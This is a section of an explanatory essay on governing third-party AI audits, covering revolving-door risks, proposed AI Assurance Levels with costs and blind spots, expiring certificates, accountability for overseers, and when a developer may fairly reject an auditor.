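Rules on changing jobs protect an overseer's information as well as its judgement. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired an inspector from the PCAOB, the American auditing regulator, who brought confidential inspection plans with him. Other PCAOB staff, including one seeking a job at KPMG, later passed on more. The firm used the information to improve the files it expected the PCAOB to check, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty. A former AI evaluator could similarly tell a developer which tests to prepare for.

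Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, but recognise that strict ones could exclude much of the small field. They suggest that someone who recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task while a different person leads the audit. The lead auditor should own no shares in the company. Auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do.

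### How much an audit can promise

An overseer can also lose trust by promising more than its evidence supports. If the Panel called a model safe after three weeks of testing and the model then caused a disaster, few people would remember the qualifications in its report. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The levels reflect the depth of the audit, so a company could be audited at the highest level and still get a terrible result.

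| Level | Time | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, with some internal information about it | Differences between written policy and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months or more | Internal records, past incidents and staff in several departments | Secret training runs and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
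| 3: high | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. At level 3, someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditors. METR's access at Anthropic appears to go beyond level 2 in some respects but falls short of level 3 because it excludes the models' architecture. The Panel, which sees only released models and whatever documents it can find, might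 not fully qualify for level 1.

Audits also go out of date, because a developer can change a model's filters or give it new tools the day after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes. This would also protect the auditor, which could not fairly be blamed for a system it had never examined.

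### Who checks the overseer

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses three tests of accountability that apply to overseers as well as developers. Others must be able to see what the overseer does, make it explain itself to a competent body, and impose consequences if it does badly. Rost rates the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices as strong on all three, though this is one analyst's judgement. The Panel would pass the first test if it published its methods. It would fail the third because only its foundation could do much to it, by cutting off its funding.

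Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors. It could give a second team the same access as the original auditors and check whether both reach the same conclusion, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated readings. To make the body harder for one government or industry to control, several governments could appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside both AI and auditing.

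That body would need an auditor too, and so would its auditor. A workable system therefore has several institutions that can each expose the others' mistakes. FINMA answered to parliament, which questioned witnesses at 79 hearings and read FINMA's internal records, and to courts, which could overturn its orders. But both acted only after the bank had failed. An overseer's failure to act is especially hard to catch in time, because a decision to wait often leaves no document to appeal against.

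An overseer could help preserve its legitimacy by keeping a record of its decisions, including decisions to do nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI developers to keep this kind of record, writing down who made each important decision, who objected and what they said, before anyone acts on it. If something goes wrong, reviewers would judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time, not just how it turned out. This would also make officials less afraid of approving something useful that carries a small risk.

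### When a developer is right to reject an overseer

A developer has good reason to keep out an overseer that has a stake in a competitor, cannot protect model weights from theft, or condemns companies without showing them the evidence. The developer can also fairly refuse to be bound by a standard that the overseer invented and no public authority has adopted. If the standard comes from a statute, the developer should take its complaint to the legislature or a court.

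These are reasons to refuse access or obedience, but they do not make a finding false. If a rival had paid for the Panel's test and other laboratories got the same result, the developer would still have a dangerous fault to fix. Enron's executives could have given many reasons to distrust the investors who bet against the company's shares, but the investors were right.

An outsider can judge whether a developer's objection is sincere by checking whether the developer also applies it to evaluators it likes. Anthropic chose Faculty, whose owner runs a joint business group with Anthropic, so it could hardly reject the Panel over a weaker commercial tie. A sincere developer should also be able to say what the Panel would have to change, and give the Panel access once it made those changes. If the developer and the Panel disagreed about whether the changes were enough, a neutral arbitrator could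 decide, since both have a stake in the answer.
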